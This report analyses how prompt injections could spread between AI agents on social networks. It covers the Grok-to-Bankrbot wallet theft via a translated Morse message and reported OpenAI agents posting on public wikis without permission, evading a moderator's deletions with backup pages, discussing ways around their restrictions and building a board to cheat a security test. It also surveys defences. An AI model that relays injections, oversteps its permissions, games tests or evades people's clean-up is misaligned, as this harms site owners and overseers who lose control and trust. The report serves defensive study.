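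The test can't provide a value for p either, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and did nothing. The number of addresses is also an imperfect count of agents, since several agents can share one address and one agent can use several. Zenity refers to more than 1,000 agents in its results but to "hundreds" in its conclusion.

Agents follow instructions from Moltbook's own server. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that an OpenClaw agent with the Moltbook add-on downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. They collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and compared agents' behaviour before and after six changes to the site's instructions. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Hard limits took effect at once, but this is weaker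 evidence that agents obey, because a server can enforce a limit whatever an agent does.

The operators chose to install the add-on, so following the checklist is not a security failure. But an intruder who controlled Moltbook's server could use the checklist to instruct all these agents at once, without an injection having to spread between them. Moltbook's owner could also use it to warn every agent about an outbreak.

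### What agents remember from a feed

A post can influence an agent later even if the agent doesn't obey it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook, using false claims about software security, financial decisions and academic references. The claims contained no instructions to the agent.

In the tested version of OpenClaw, from January 2026, an agent periodically checked its feeds in the same session as its conversation with the user. If the agent read a false claim during a check, the user normally couldn't see it, but the claim stayed in the text that the model received when the user next asked a question. If the agent then saved notes from the session, the claim could enter its long-term memory, often without any record of its source.

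The false claims misled agents in up to 61% of tests within the same session. Routine saving moved them into long-term memory in up to 91% of tests, and they influenced up to 76% of answers in later sessions. These are the highest rates across different conditions, so multiplying them would not give the chance that a typical post affects a typical agent. The false claims still carried over into later sessions even when the researchers mixed them with harmless posts and let OpenClaw trim its context as usual.

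The experiment supports the earlier concern that an agent's saved notes can outlast a deleted post. But its main results concern agents that misled their own users rather than agents that repeated a claim to other agents, so they are evidence of persistence more than of spread.

In the short term, apparent agreement from others had the strongest influence on whether an agent believed a claim. A self-propagating injection could create the appearance of agreement as it spread, because each new copy would make it look more popular. The chance that an agent passes it on might then rise during an outbreak, whereas it is constant in the simple formula for R. That would make early removal more valuable. It's uncertain whether this applies to instructions, though, since an agent may be more suspicious of a repeated command than of a repeated claim.

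### Whether agents passed injections on

In its account of its live test on Moltbook, Zenity Labs says it noticed other agents publishing variations of its posts, and gives three examples. This is the closest thing to evidence of spread on Moltbook. It suggests that agents, or the people behind them, reused the text, but it doesn't show that the new versions led any further agents to the page, which would be the next hop.

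Identical posts are no better as evidence that an injection is spreading itself, because one operation can publish them under many names. *Agents in the Wild* reports that one operation published the same cryptocurrency post 2,411 times under 136 names. Overall, 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as similar names, matching hours of activity or duplicate content.

Much of Moltbook's activity came from people. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that, according to an exposed database, the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. People could also dictate a post to their agent word for word. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that people were also involved in the attacks, manipulating the bots in addition to any bots manipulating each other.

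Li tried to separate autonomous posting from human-influenced posting by looking at when agents posted. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person is likely to prompt an agent at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, would score about 0.25. Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

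The method probably overstates human control. Moltbook told agents to post when they had something to share, so an agent could check the site on schedule and still post irregularly. Li's main test of the method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive operators, but it doesn't establish that the operators wrote the posts.

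Whether an injection spreads also depends less on who writes an agent's usual posts than on what the agent does when it reads. An agent whose owner dictates its posts may still check its feed every half hour and act on what it finds. The evidence of human direction is a good reason to doubt that spontaneous ideas were spreading among agents on Moltbook, but only a moderate reason to think that an injection could not spread among them.

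Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors on the site never returned to the discussion under their own post, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. An injection in a comment would therefore rarely reach the post's author through that discussion, though other agents could still read it there without replying.

The short time that posts stayed visible may have limited spread more. During Zenity's test, cryptocurrency spam filled the main community so quickly that a new post stayed among the newest for about five to ten minutes, and sometimes for less than one. If agents check the newest posts every 30 minutes, between a sixth and a third of them would see a post that lasted five to ten minutes. If they check every four hours or more, as Li describes, only about one agent in 24 would see a post that lasted ten minutes. A few old posts stayed at the top of the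 most popular list for over two weeks, and agents read them repeatedly, but a new post had almost no chance of joining them.

Spam may thus have protected agents by burying injections. Less spam would give each post a larger audience, which would benefit users but also raise c, the number of agents that read each copy of an injection. Moltbook also suspended one of Zenity's accounts for a day after it repeated a post. However, a rule against repetition by one account would do little against a self-propagating injection, because each agent would need to post the text only once.

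A researcher from the security company Tenable, who joined Moltbook posing as a bot, found it hard to tell real agents from fake ones but saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents in bulk. 10a Labs says it didn't try to measure whether exposure changed agents' behaviour. Together, the studies document thousands of posted injections and some agents that act on strangers' posts, but no confirmed case of an agent obeying an injection, reposting it and so infecting another agent.

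### Grok and Bankrbot

In May 2026, an agent on X passed an instruction to another agent, with expensive results. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly when X users mention it. Bankrbot is an agent on X that can transfer cryptocurrency in response to written requests. Its company, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts and the public record of the transaction. A membership token in Grok's wallet had reportedly expanded what the wallet could do. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker had sent the token. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a plain-English payment request addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply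 as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

The tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had come back and that the token's community would discuss the rest. The attacker's original post is gone, so CryptoSlate could not examine its exact wording.

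An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok so that one language model could not instruct another. Bankr lost that protection when it rewrote the agent. After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed out that owners can switch off transfers requested through replies on X.

This was a single hop on a live network. The injection did not self-propagate, because Bankrbot made a payment and did not post the instruction for others to follow. The attacker also knew which two agents were involved and could tailor the message to them, an advantage that the author of a spreading post lacks.

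The case still shows a weakness in the usual way of thinking about p, because Grok didn't have to obey the payment request to pass it on. It only had to translate a message, a normal task for a chatbot. An agent that quotes, translates or summarises posts could relay an injection in the same way, even if its model always refused to follow the instruction. Training models to resist injections would not necessarily prevent this. A fixed rule in the receiving program blocked the relayed instructions until Bankr removed the rule.

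### Clawstr, Bluesky and the public record

X and Moltbook each have an owner who can intervene. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments on Moltbook, and that such automated posting fell from 32.1% to 0.5% of activity after the site acted against it. Moltbook also shut down completely for 44 hours when its database proved insecure.

Neither step would be possible on Clawstr, because it runs on Nostr, where other relays can keep a post that one relay drops. Clawstr's makers present this resistance to removal as a benefit, and it is one for an agent whose posts a company might censor. But it would protect an injected post just as well, so stopping an outbreak there would depend mostly on the agents' operators.

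Bluesky has more central control, but operators can connect agents to it with add-ons, as they do with Moltbook. Auditors have flagged some of these add-ons because they let an agent read strangers' posts and publish its own. These two abilities meet two of the three conditions for spread. The warnings are about what the add-ons make possible, so they should not count as reports of an attack, and almost any useful social add-on would deserve the same warning.

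None of the cases described here is a self-propagating injection that spread on a federated network. In March 2026, *AgentWorm* still treated such injections as a threat to identify before they appeared in the wild. In August, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* described Morris II as proof that such an attack is feasible, not as a worm seen on public email. OpenAI's September report also included no known case outside its tests.

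A search of research preprints found experiments and analyses but no cases outside the laboratory. The search did not cover news reports or posts on the federated networks, so it can't rule out an outbreak that administrators noticed but researchers have not yet described.

An outbreak would also be harder to find on these networks than on Moltbook, where Simula has kept a public archive of posts since the first week. Researchers can watch most of Bluesky through its firehose, but on the Fediverse and Nostr they would have to gather posts from many servers or relays. Even a complete collection would not show what each agent had read before it posted. The same difficulty arises on public wikis, where agents left messages in 2026.

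## The 2026 case of agents leaving messages on public wikis

On 4 September 2026, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that AI agents had spent weeks writing to one another on DSEWiki, a public German wiki for software developers. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes the wiki as 25 years old and largely inactive. About half of the agents' usernames suggested a link to OpenAI, which later confirmed that the agents were its own. No attacker took part, but the agents used each other's messages. A volunteer tried to remove the messages but could not keep up.

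### Six weeks on DSEWiki

OpenAI has not publicly explained why its agents did this. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, Reuters) reports the researchers' likely explanation, that OpenAI had set the agents demanding research questions and let them read the web but not post on it. The tasks seem to have had a time limit. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) says the agents left one another answers to finish in time. Some messages were also about ways around the agents' restrictions.

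The main dates come from Willison's summary and from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Made test edits | |
| 24 May | Began posting on DSEWiki | |
| 2 June | | A moderator noticed the posts and deleted them |
| 16 June | Began a week of about 13,000 edits | |
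| 19 June | Made backup copies of pages | The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order |
| 21 June | | Someone on OpenAI's own network looked at the wiki |
| 22 June | Stopped editing | |
| 1–2 July | Made a last burst of edits on another topic | |

*OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists three totals from news reports. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki. The researchers found about 17,000 posts there, and about 18,000 including other sites. The Reuters figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the researchers' count. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 on DSEWiki, which seems to be an error.

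Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents wrote these posts. The agents used more than 3,700 names, but they chose the names themselves, and one agent could have used several.

The edits rose from fewer than 200 a day in the first three weeks to nearly 1,900 a day in the week from 16 June. The posts can't provide an estimate of R, because OpenAI decided how many agents to run. A larger batch of tests would have produced a similar jump to the one that a self-propagating injection with R above 1 could produce.

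The wiki posts are better evidence than the duplicate posts on Moltbook that agents read one another's messages. In June the agents began to address one another and pool their answers, as tbreak reports. But the researchers had to work from the agents' posts without seeing their reasoning, and Ars Technica notes that this left gaps in the researchers' account of what the agents did.

It's also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that OpenAI may have been training the model during these tasks, so that later agents had already learned where to look. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Willison wrote. If this is true, the wiki's location spread partly through the model itself, and no administrator could have removed it from the model by deleting pages.

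### Deletions and backup copies

The wiki's moderator found the posts nine days after they began, which is quick for a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* incorrectly states that nobody noticed them until late August.

The deletions hardly slowed the agents. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, by noze, reports edits on 26 of the 30 days before the stop. During the busiest week the agents made more than one edit a minute, day and night, which was too fast for a volunteer removing pages by hand to keep up with.

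The agents also adapted to the clean-up. On 19 June one of them warned that somebody appeared to be deleting pages alphabetically, and named another page to use if the current one was deleted. Agents made backup copies that the moderator would reach last, so that a later agent could find the messages even if the page it started from was about to be deleted. To remove the messages, a moderator has to find the backup pages as well as the original, preferably before deleting anything that would alert the agents.

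Closing DSEWiki to new edits would probably have worked better than deletion, and the site would have lost little, since it got only about two edits a year. A busy wiki or a Mastodon server couldn't do the same without stopping its users from posting. Closing DSEWiki might also have sent the agents to other sites, where they were already posting.

The deleted messages also remained available. The researchers rebuilt the pages from the wiki's edit history and published them, and Willison turned the data into a database that anyone can search or download. This helped people understand the case, and most of the messages concerned answers to research questions. Publishing a working injection this way could put it back in front of agents after a moderator had removed it. Researchers would have to withhold the active wording, as Måløy did with the Copilot for Word attack.

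### The stop on 22 June

Several observers think OpenAI ended the activity. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from the company's San Francisco network first appeared on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and that the edits stopped the next day. The researchers called the drop "likely due to OpenAI intervention" (quoted in Import AI, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports the same interpretation in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

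The timing is strong circumstantial evidence, but OpenAI has not said what it did that day. The tests might have finished. Even then, the agents would have stopped because their operator no longer ran them, not because of anything the wiki's moderator did.

The edits on 1 and 2 July show that the stop was incomplete. OpenAI may have started another set of tests or missed some agents the first time.

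A separate case from the same summer suggests that deleting messages is less effective than stopping the agents that write them. During a security test, OpenAI's agents built a message board in a shared software repository. MindStudio's *OpenAI Agents Built a Secret Message Board to Cheat a Security Test* reports that the company found the board around 4 July, deleted it and closed the route the agents had used. New agents had built a replacement by 8 July, even though OpenAI had far more control over the repository than a volunteer has over a public wiki. The new agents presumably had the same reasons to communicate as the old ones.

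### What OpenAI acknowledged and disputed

On the day the researchers published, an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents were the company's or when it had learned of them, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident".

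OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a research matter because it saw the agents' behaviour as another example of the misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) it had already described in research publications. It contrasted this with the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where OpenAI's agents compromised another firm's systems. OpenAI disclosed that breach the day after a conventional security response.

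OpenAI disputed other parts of the story. *Incident 1668* in the AI Incident Database records that the company objected to calling the wiki activity hacking. OpenAI also complained that it had not seen the researchers' report before publication, and said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. Reuters reported that legal advisers were among those who had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI replied that it was false that its legal team had discouraged one. Willison calls this denial "quite narrow", and it doesn't address whether anyone else at the company resisted a wider investigation.

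Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues, based on visits to the wiki, that the company knew in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. Both accounts could be right if the staff who looked at the wiki in June did not tell senior officials until later.

If somebody at OpenAI did stop the agents on 22 June, more than ten weeks passed before other affected owners had any public reason to check their sites. OpenAI said on 5 September that it was still notifying those its models had affected in less significant ways. Four days later Helmut Leitner, a retired developer who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that the company had not been in touch. DSEWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Leitner held "the people and organizations behind it" responsible, not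 the AI.

Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, usually within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Mowshowitz wants disclosure to be mandatory. A requirement to tell affected sites directly would matter at least as much to the owner of a small wiki, because reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't remove the messages from the wiki's pages.

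### More sites in the following week

After the researchers published their data, other people quickly found more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to an AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. Within hours, Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites the report hadn't mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

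By 9 September, the volunteer group Swarmchasers had listed at least 14 additional sites, the researcher Andrew Yoon had listed 18, and Von Arx's group had listed 23. These lists overlap, so adding them together would count many sites more than once. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed six sets of findings and could not verify every site, but the investigators they interviewed all agreed on more than 10.

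Most of the finds were small. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives the example of a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. On some text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agent activity also turned up on wikis about games, a hobbyist site about text editors and two personal websites in Poland.

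Investigators mostly recognised the agents by text, usernames or obscure questions that also appeared on DSEWiki. This method works well for finding more messages from the same group of agents, but it would miss agents that used other names and worked on other tasks, so even the count of 23 may be too low. However, Axios reports that much of the activity had not been independently confirmed and that most of the new sites had not yet been linked to any company.

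Neglected sites are useful meeting points for agents. A new post on Moltbook could drop out of sight within minutes, whereas a page on a dormant wiki stays at the same address until someone deletes it, and few people are likely to see it and object. Spammers have found similar freedom on abandoned Mastodon servers. But DSEWiki was not abandoned, and its moderator acted within days. Even a site with a conscientious owner can be unable to handle a thousand times its normal traffic.

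Agents had less success on the sites of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In October the foundation reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia pages, but the edits were never published. Agents that were probably OpenAI's had also left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but Greig (2026) wrote in *Wikimedia Foundation* that this "did not appear to turn into coordination". Wikipedia's rules and active editors may explain some of the difference, but they don't explain why agents that could write in the note-taking tool apparently didn't build on one another's notes. Perhaps too few agents used it.

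### How this differs from an injection attack

OpenAI's agents wrote the messages on DSEWiki for other OpenAI agents with similar tasks, and a message with a correct answer helped its reader do what OpenAI had asked. A hostile injection has to turn an agent away from its task, often against its safety training. How readily these agents used one another's messages is therefore weak evidence about p, the chance that an agent passes on an attacker's text.

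The backup copies are the closest parallel to self-propagation, but agents made them to preserve useful information. The published accounts don't describe a message that made each reader copy it again.

The case undermines the assumption that agents will distrust text from strangers on a public page. Anyone could have edited DSEWiki under a name like those the agents used, so an outsider who found the wiki in June could have added a false answer or an injection among the real messages. There is no report that anyone did, and the agents might have ignored it, but they had no obvious way to tell who had written each message.

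Agents other than OpenAI's have also set up a message board. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents in separate runs, most using Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions for later agents in a public code repository, according to the law firm Steptoe. Import AI expects such channels to become more common as agents grow more capable. So far, the clear examples involve agents that worked for one organisation on related tasks. Agents that work for unconnected people on unrelated tasks have less to gain from one another's notes.

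The activity could end in a day because OpenAI ran all the agents and could stop them at once. By then, the moderator had been deleting pages for almost three weeks. On a federated network, a self-propagating injection could reach agents run by thousands of different operators, each able to switch off only its own.

Someone would also have to find those operators. Many of the agents on DSEWiki put OpenAI's name in their usernames, and about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft presumably could have identified its customer. An agent running on a home computer and posting under an invented name would leave an administrator much less evidence of who operated it.

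## Defences available without a central moderator

Control over the agents on a federated network is usually divided. A developer trains the agent's model, an operator decides what the agent may do, and administrators control the servers where it posts. Each can lower R, but none can make the others act.

### Training models to resist

A developer can lower p, the chance that an agent passes an injection on, by training the model against attacks. OpenAI describes doing this with GPT-Red, the attacking model that also found the self-replicating injections. GPT-Red trained alongside a group of defender models. In each exercise, it controlled something a defender would read, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked. The defender earned one if it resisted the attack and still finished its original task, so it could not earn a reward by refusing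 to do anything.

In a set of scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. It also practised on a simulated copy of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the model's normal capabilities did not suffer. An injection in a post is an indirect attack, because it reaches the model through content that the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the resulting GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of 3.77% on indirect attacks. That is about 75 times its 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

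Newer models do better, though not equally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. GPT-6 Sol, a model of the same generation, scored 97.13% on indirect injection defense (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Readers per copy needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | About 27 |
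| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | About 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | About 476 |

The last column treats each failure rate as p, which is only a rough guide. The rates are averages over many attacks, but an outbreak needs only one text that works well. A model could resist 99.79% of attacks and still follow one text 30% of the time. The attacks also had harmful goals, which models are trained to refuse, so a harmless injection like Xiao's might succeed more often.

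Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026 to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The contests took place months before Astra's release, so attacks written specifically for Astra might succeed more often.

Another of OpenAI's tests more closely resembles a social network. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing earlier messages telling it to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. Astra's result is encouraging, especially since OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures, but the test did not measure whether an agent copied the messages elsewhere.

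OpenAI doesn't expect training to end prompt injection. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser, it compares the problem to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), objects that searching for attacks can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic", because the limits on whose instructions an agent should follow remain unclear.

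That objection matters most to an operator whose agent can access a bank account, because even one successful injection is unacceptable there. Containing an outbreak doesn't require stopping every injection, only keeping R, the average number of other agents each compromised agent infects, below 1.

### One weakness, one fix

A widely used model is a shared weakness, but one fix to it can also protect many agents. Suppose 10 agents read each copy of an injection, and the agents use three models:

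| Model | Share of agents | p before the fix | p after A's developer fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 30% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

R is 10 × (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 2.05 before the fix and 0.55 after it. The developer of model A can therefore end the outbreak alone. If the developers of B and C made their models completely resistant instead, R would still be 1.8.

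In December 2025, after its automated attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a more resistant model and gave it to every Atlas user. OpenAI says it can do the same with attacks it observes in the wild, by imitating them and training against the results. In its post, OpenAI doesn't say how long this takes, so it is unclear whether the method could help with the first outbreak or only with later ones.

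Even a single company may not update all its products at once. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, but the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). That update wasn't an emergency fix, though, and OpenAI might move faster for one.

Large developers may also be able to spot an outbreak early. OpenAI monitors all tool use by the Astra agents it serves to customers for signs that the model is acting against its developers' or users' intentions. If a hundred agents with unrelated operators began posting variations of the same text, OpenAI could notice before any server administrator. However, it would see only its own models' activity, and its monitoring would have to flag reposting as a problem.

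### What operators can restrict

Operators can limit what an agent does after it reads an injection, so their defences can work even when the model obeys the injection. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested this kind of defence on OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a real server with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts controlled by the researchers. The paper reports results for 169 attacks, with goals such as stealing private files or transferring money.

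Without the added defence, between 10.7% and 29.6% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Success rates varied even more by route than by model. All 15 attacks sent through group chats worked on all five models. Of the 50 attacks placed in a public online tutorial, 20% worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none worked on the other four models.

One reason was that OpenClaw labelled messages from other group members the same way as messages from the agent's owner when it passed them to the model. The group messages also addressed the agent directly, so the label may not explain the whole difference. An add-on for a social network could make the same mistake with replies and mentions. Its developer could correct the label without removing any of the agent's functions, although labels alone do not create a secure boundary.

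The researchers' defence had two layers. The first screened text for signs of injection before the model read it. The second checked each action the agent requested and either allowed it, blocked it or held it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested with the defence, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero.

To measure how much the defence disrupts the agent's work, Zhao and colleagues ran the defended agent on 123 ordinary tasks. The defence held 8 of the agent's 899 actions for review and blocked one. If each interruption affected a different task, about 7% of tasks were interrupted. They did not compare how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defence, so the loss of usefulness remains uncertain.

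The result probably won't carry over directly to a social network. The researchers added seven rules for the resources that their attacks targeted, such as wallets and email, and they don't claim that the rules offer general protection. They also didn't test whether the agent would repost an injection. Most agents rarely transfer money, so reviewing each transfer causes few interruptions. A social agent posts all day, so a rule that reviewed every post would interrupt it constantly, but allowing posts without review would let a self-propagating injection through.

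The most reliable defence is to use an agent that can read strangers' posts but has no account to post from. OpenAI recommends something similar for Atlas, whose agent can browse while logged out. A logged-out agent can still tell its operator what people are discussing, but it can't repost or reply.

An operator who wants an active account could use two agents, one to read and one to post. The reading agent could send the posting agent only fixed choices, such as "like post 14", because a written summary could pass on the injection, much as Grok's translation did. The choices could not include reposting, which would show the original injection to more agents. These limits would rule out most conversation.

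**Human approval.** Asking a person to approve every post would work like Outlook's permission prompt. OpenAI instead gives its agents a policy that lists when they must ask. In simulated office work designed to cause mistakes, the policy reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with unauthorised messages to outsiders from 12.9% to 8.4%. For Astra, the share fell only from 1.7% to 1.4%.

Those tests covered mistakes in general rather than injections, but they show that this kind of approval can fail because the model has to recognise when to ask. The program around the model could enforce approval more dependably, but the operator would have to read every draft. After hundreds of harmless ones, the operator might start approving them without looking.

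**Slower posting.** A limit on posts per day does little to reduce R, because each agent needs to publish an injection only once. A delay before each post can still slow the spread. If agents normally pass an injection on within 30 minutes, ten hops take five hours. If their software also holds each post for six hours, ten hops take more than two and a half days, and operators can cancel posts that are still waiting. However, the delay also makes every reply six hours late.

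**Clean memory.** After an outbreak, an operator can restore the agent's notes from a copy saved before it read the injection, though this also erases any useful notes made since then. The operator should keep the agent offline until somebody has removed the post or fixed the weakness, because otherwise it can read and save the injection again. Keeping notes from social feeds in a separate file would make cleanup easier, since the operator could delete that file without losing the agent's notes on its owner's work.

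Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped injections from spreading in paired conversations by adding a warning to their agents' instructions. The warning leaves the agents almost as useful as before, but there is no evidence yet that it would work as well on a public network.

### Labels and rules for automated accounts

Mastodon lets account owners label their accounts as automated. Agents could use this label to avoid reading one another's posts, although it doesn't show whether a post is dangerous. An injection posted from a human's account might still infect the agents that read it, but other agents would skip the copies those agents posted, however the copies were worded. If 80% of the agents passing on an injection were accurately labelled and every agent skipped labelled accounts, R would fall from 3 to 0.6.

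That depends on operators labelling their agents honestly, and they may have little reason to. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders who described themselves as autonomous AI agents, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first sender reported that CAPTCHAs had stopped it from opening accounts on four Mastodon servers and most of the Lemmy servers it tried, and that sites treated bots that declared themselves no better than bots that didn't.

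Mastodon lets existing accounts label themselves as bots, so the email's claim that bots have no way to do this is overstated. But its point about incentives is reasonable. If servers reject declared agents and can't detect the others, operators who want an account won't disclose that it is for an agent.

The second email reported a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy servers. Its sender contacted 497 servers and got responses from 477, of which 257 required an application. Eight of those application forms (3.1%) used prompt injection as a defence, with an instruction meant to expose bots. A person would ignore the instruction, but a language model might follow it and reveal itself.

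A reader asked Schneier whether the source might be a person posing as an AI. He replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. The sender published the survey tool, so other people can check the count regardless of who wrote the email.

In the survey, 67,110 of 530,509 users, about 13%, were on servers with such a form, and 58,455 of them were on one large server. According to the email, only three of the eight instructions asked for an answer that software could check, and the trick catches only naive models.

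That last limitation matters less for containing an outbreak than it seems. An agent that obeys the instruction in the form might also obey an injection in a post, so the form may turn away some of the agents most likely to spread one. The link is weak, because an agent filling in a form has better reason to follow the form's instructions than those in a stranger's post. The form also misses agents whose operators opened their accounts by hand and agents that joined before the server added the instruction.

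A server can also ban all agents, as datasci.social did. If its moderators can find the agents, the ban protects other servers from what those agents would have posted. But agents on other servers can still read one another's posts, so bans on a few servers would make little difference.

It seems unlikely that all servers would agree. Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, interviewed 20 people active on Mastodon, Bluesky or both. Few of their views were simply for or against AI. The same person might accept one use and reject another, depending on how it worked and who controlled it. The interviews covered tools that write, edit or summarise posts. Agents that post by themselves, which the interviews did not cover, might provoke stronger reactions.

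Users can also block accounts without waiting for a rule. Mahinpei and colleagues note that Attie, an AI tool that Bluesky's developers released in early 2026, soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network. Blocking can protect the people who do it, but even on this scale it doesn't change what other people's agents read.

### Whether servers would catch reworded copies

| Defence | Would it catch a reworded copy? | What it would still miss |
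|---|---|---|
| Labels for automated accounts | Yes, if agents skip labelled accounts | Agents without a label |
| Ban on agents | Yes, if moderators find the agent | Agents on other servers |
| Limit on posting rate | Only from an account that posts many copies | Agents that post one copy each |
| Filter for known text | Only if enough of the text stays the same | Heavily reworded copies |
| AT Protocol labelling service | Possibly, if it judges meaning | Agents that ignore its labels |

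Some servers also restrict new accounts. According to the first email to Schneier, lemmy.world deleted one of the sender's posts because the account was less than seven days old. Like other registration controls, that rule would mainly delay an attacker's first copies.

The AT Protocol's labelling services could help more, because anyone can run one and its labels apply to posts from every host. Such a service could use a language model to look for posts that give agents instructions, instead of searching for particular words. It would catch some reworded copies but also flag people discussing an injection or warning others about it. An attacker could also test new wording against the service.

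The labels would protect an agent only if they were applied before the model read a post and the agent's software checked them first. Bluesky's own labeler took days to apply some of its labels, while an agent may read a post within seconds. Operators could have their agents read only posts that are at least an hour old, which would give a fast labeling service time to work. Few people would notice the delay in a daily summary, but it would spoil a live conversation.

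### A hypothetical outbreak

Suppose an injection starts to spread at 2 a.m. on a weekday among agents with Mastodon accounts. If R is 2 and each hop takes 30 minutes, there are 7 copies after an hour and 511 after four hours. At that rate there would be more than 130,000 after eight hours, although the injection would probably run out of susceptible agents first.

Probably nobody would recognise the outbreak in the first hour. Seven odd posts on several servers would look like seven unrelated mistakes. A user might report one, but most servers have no moderator on duty at night. A model developer that monitors its agents might see the pattern if all the affected agents used its model.

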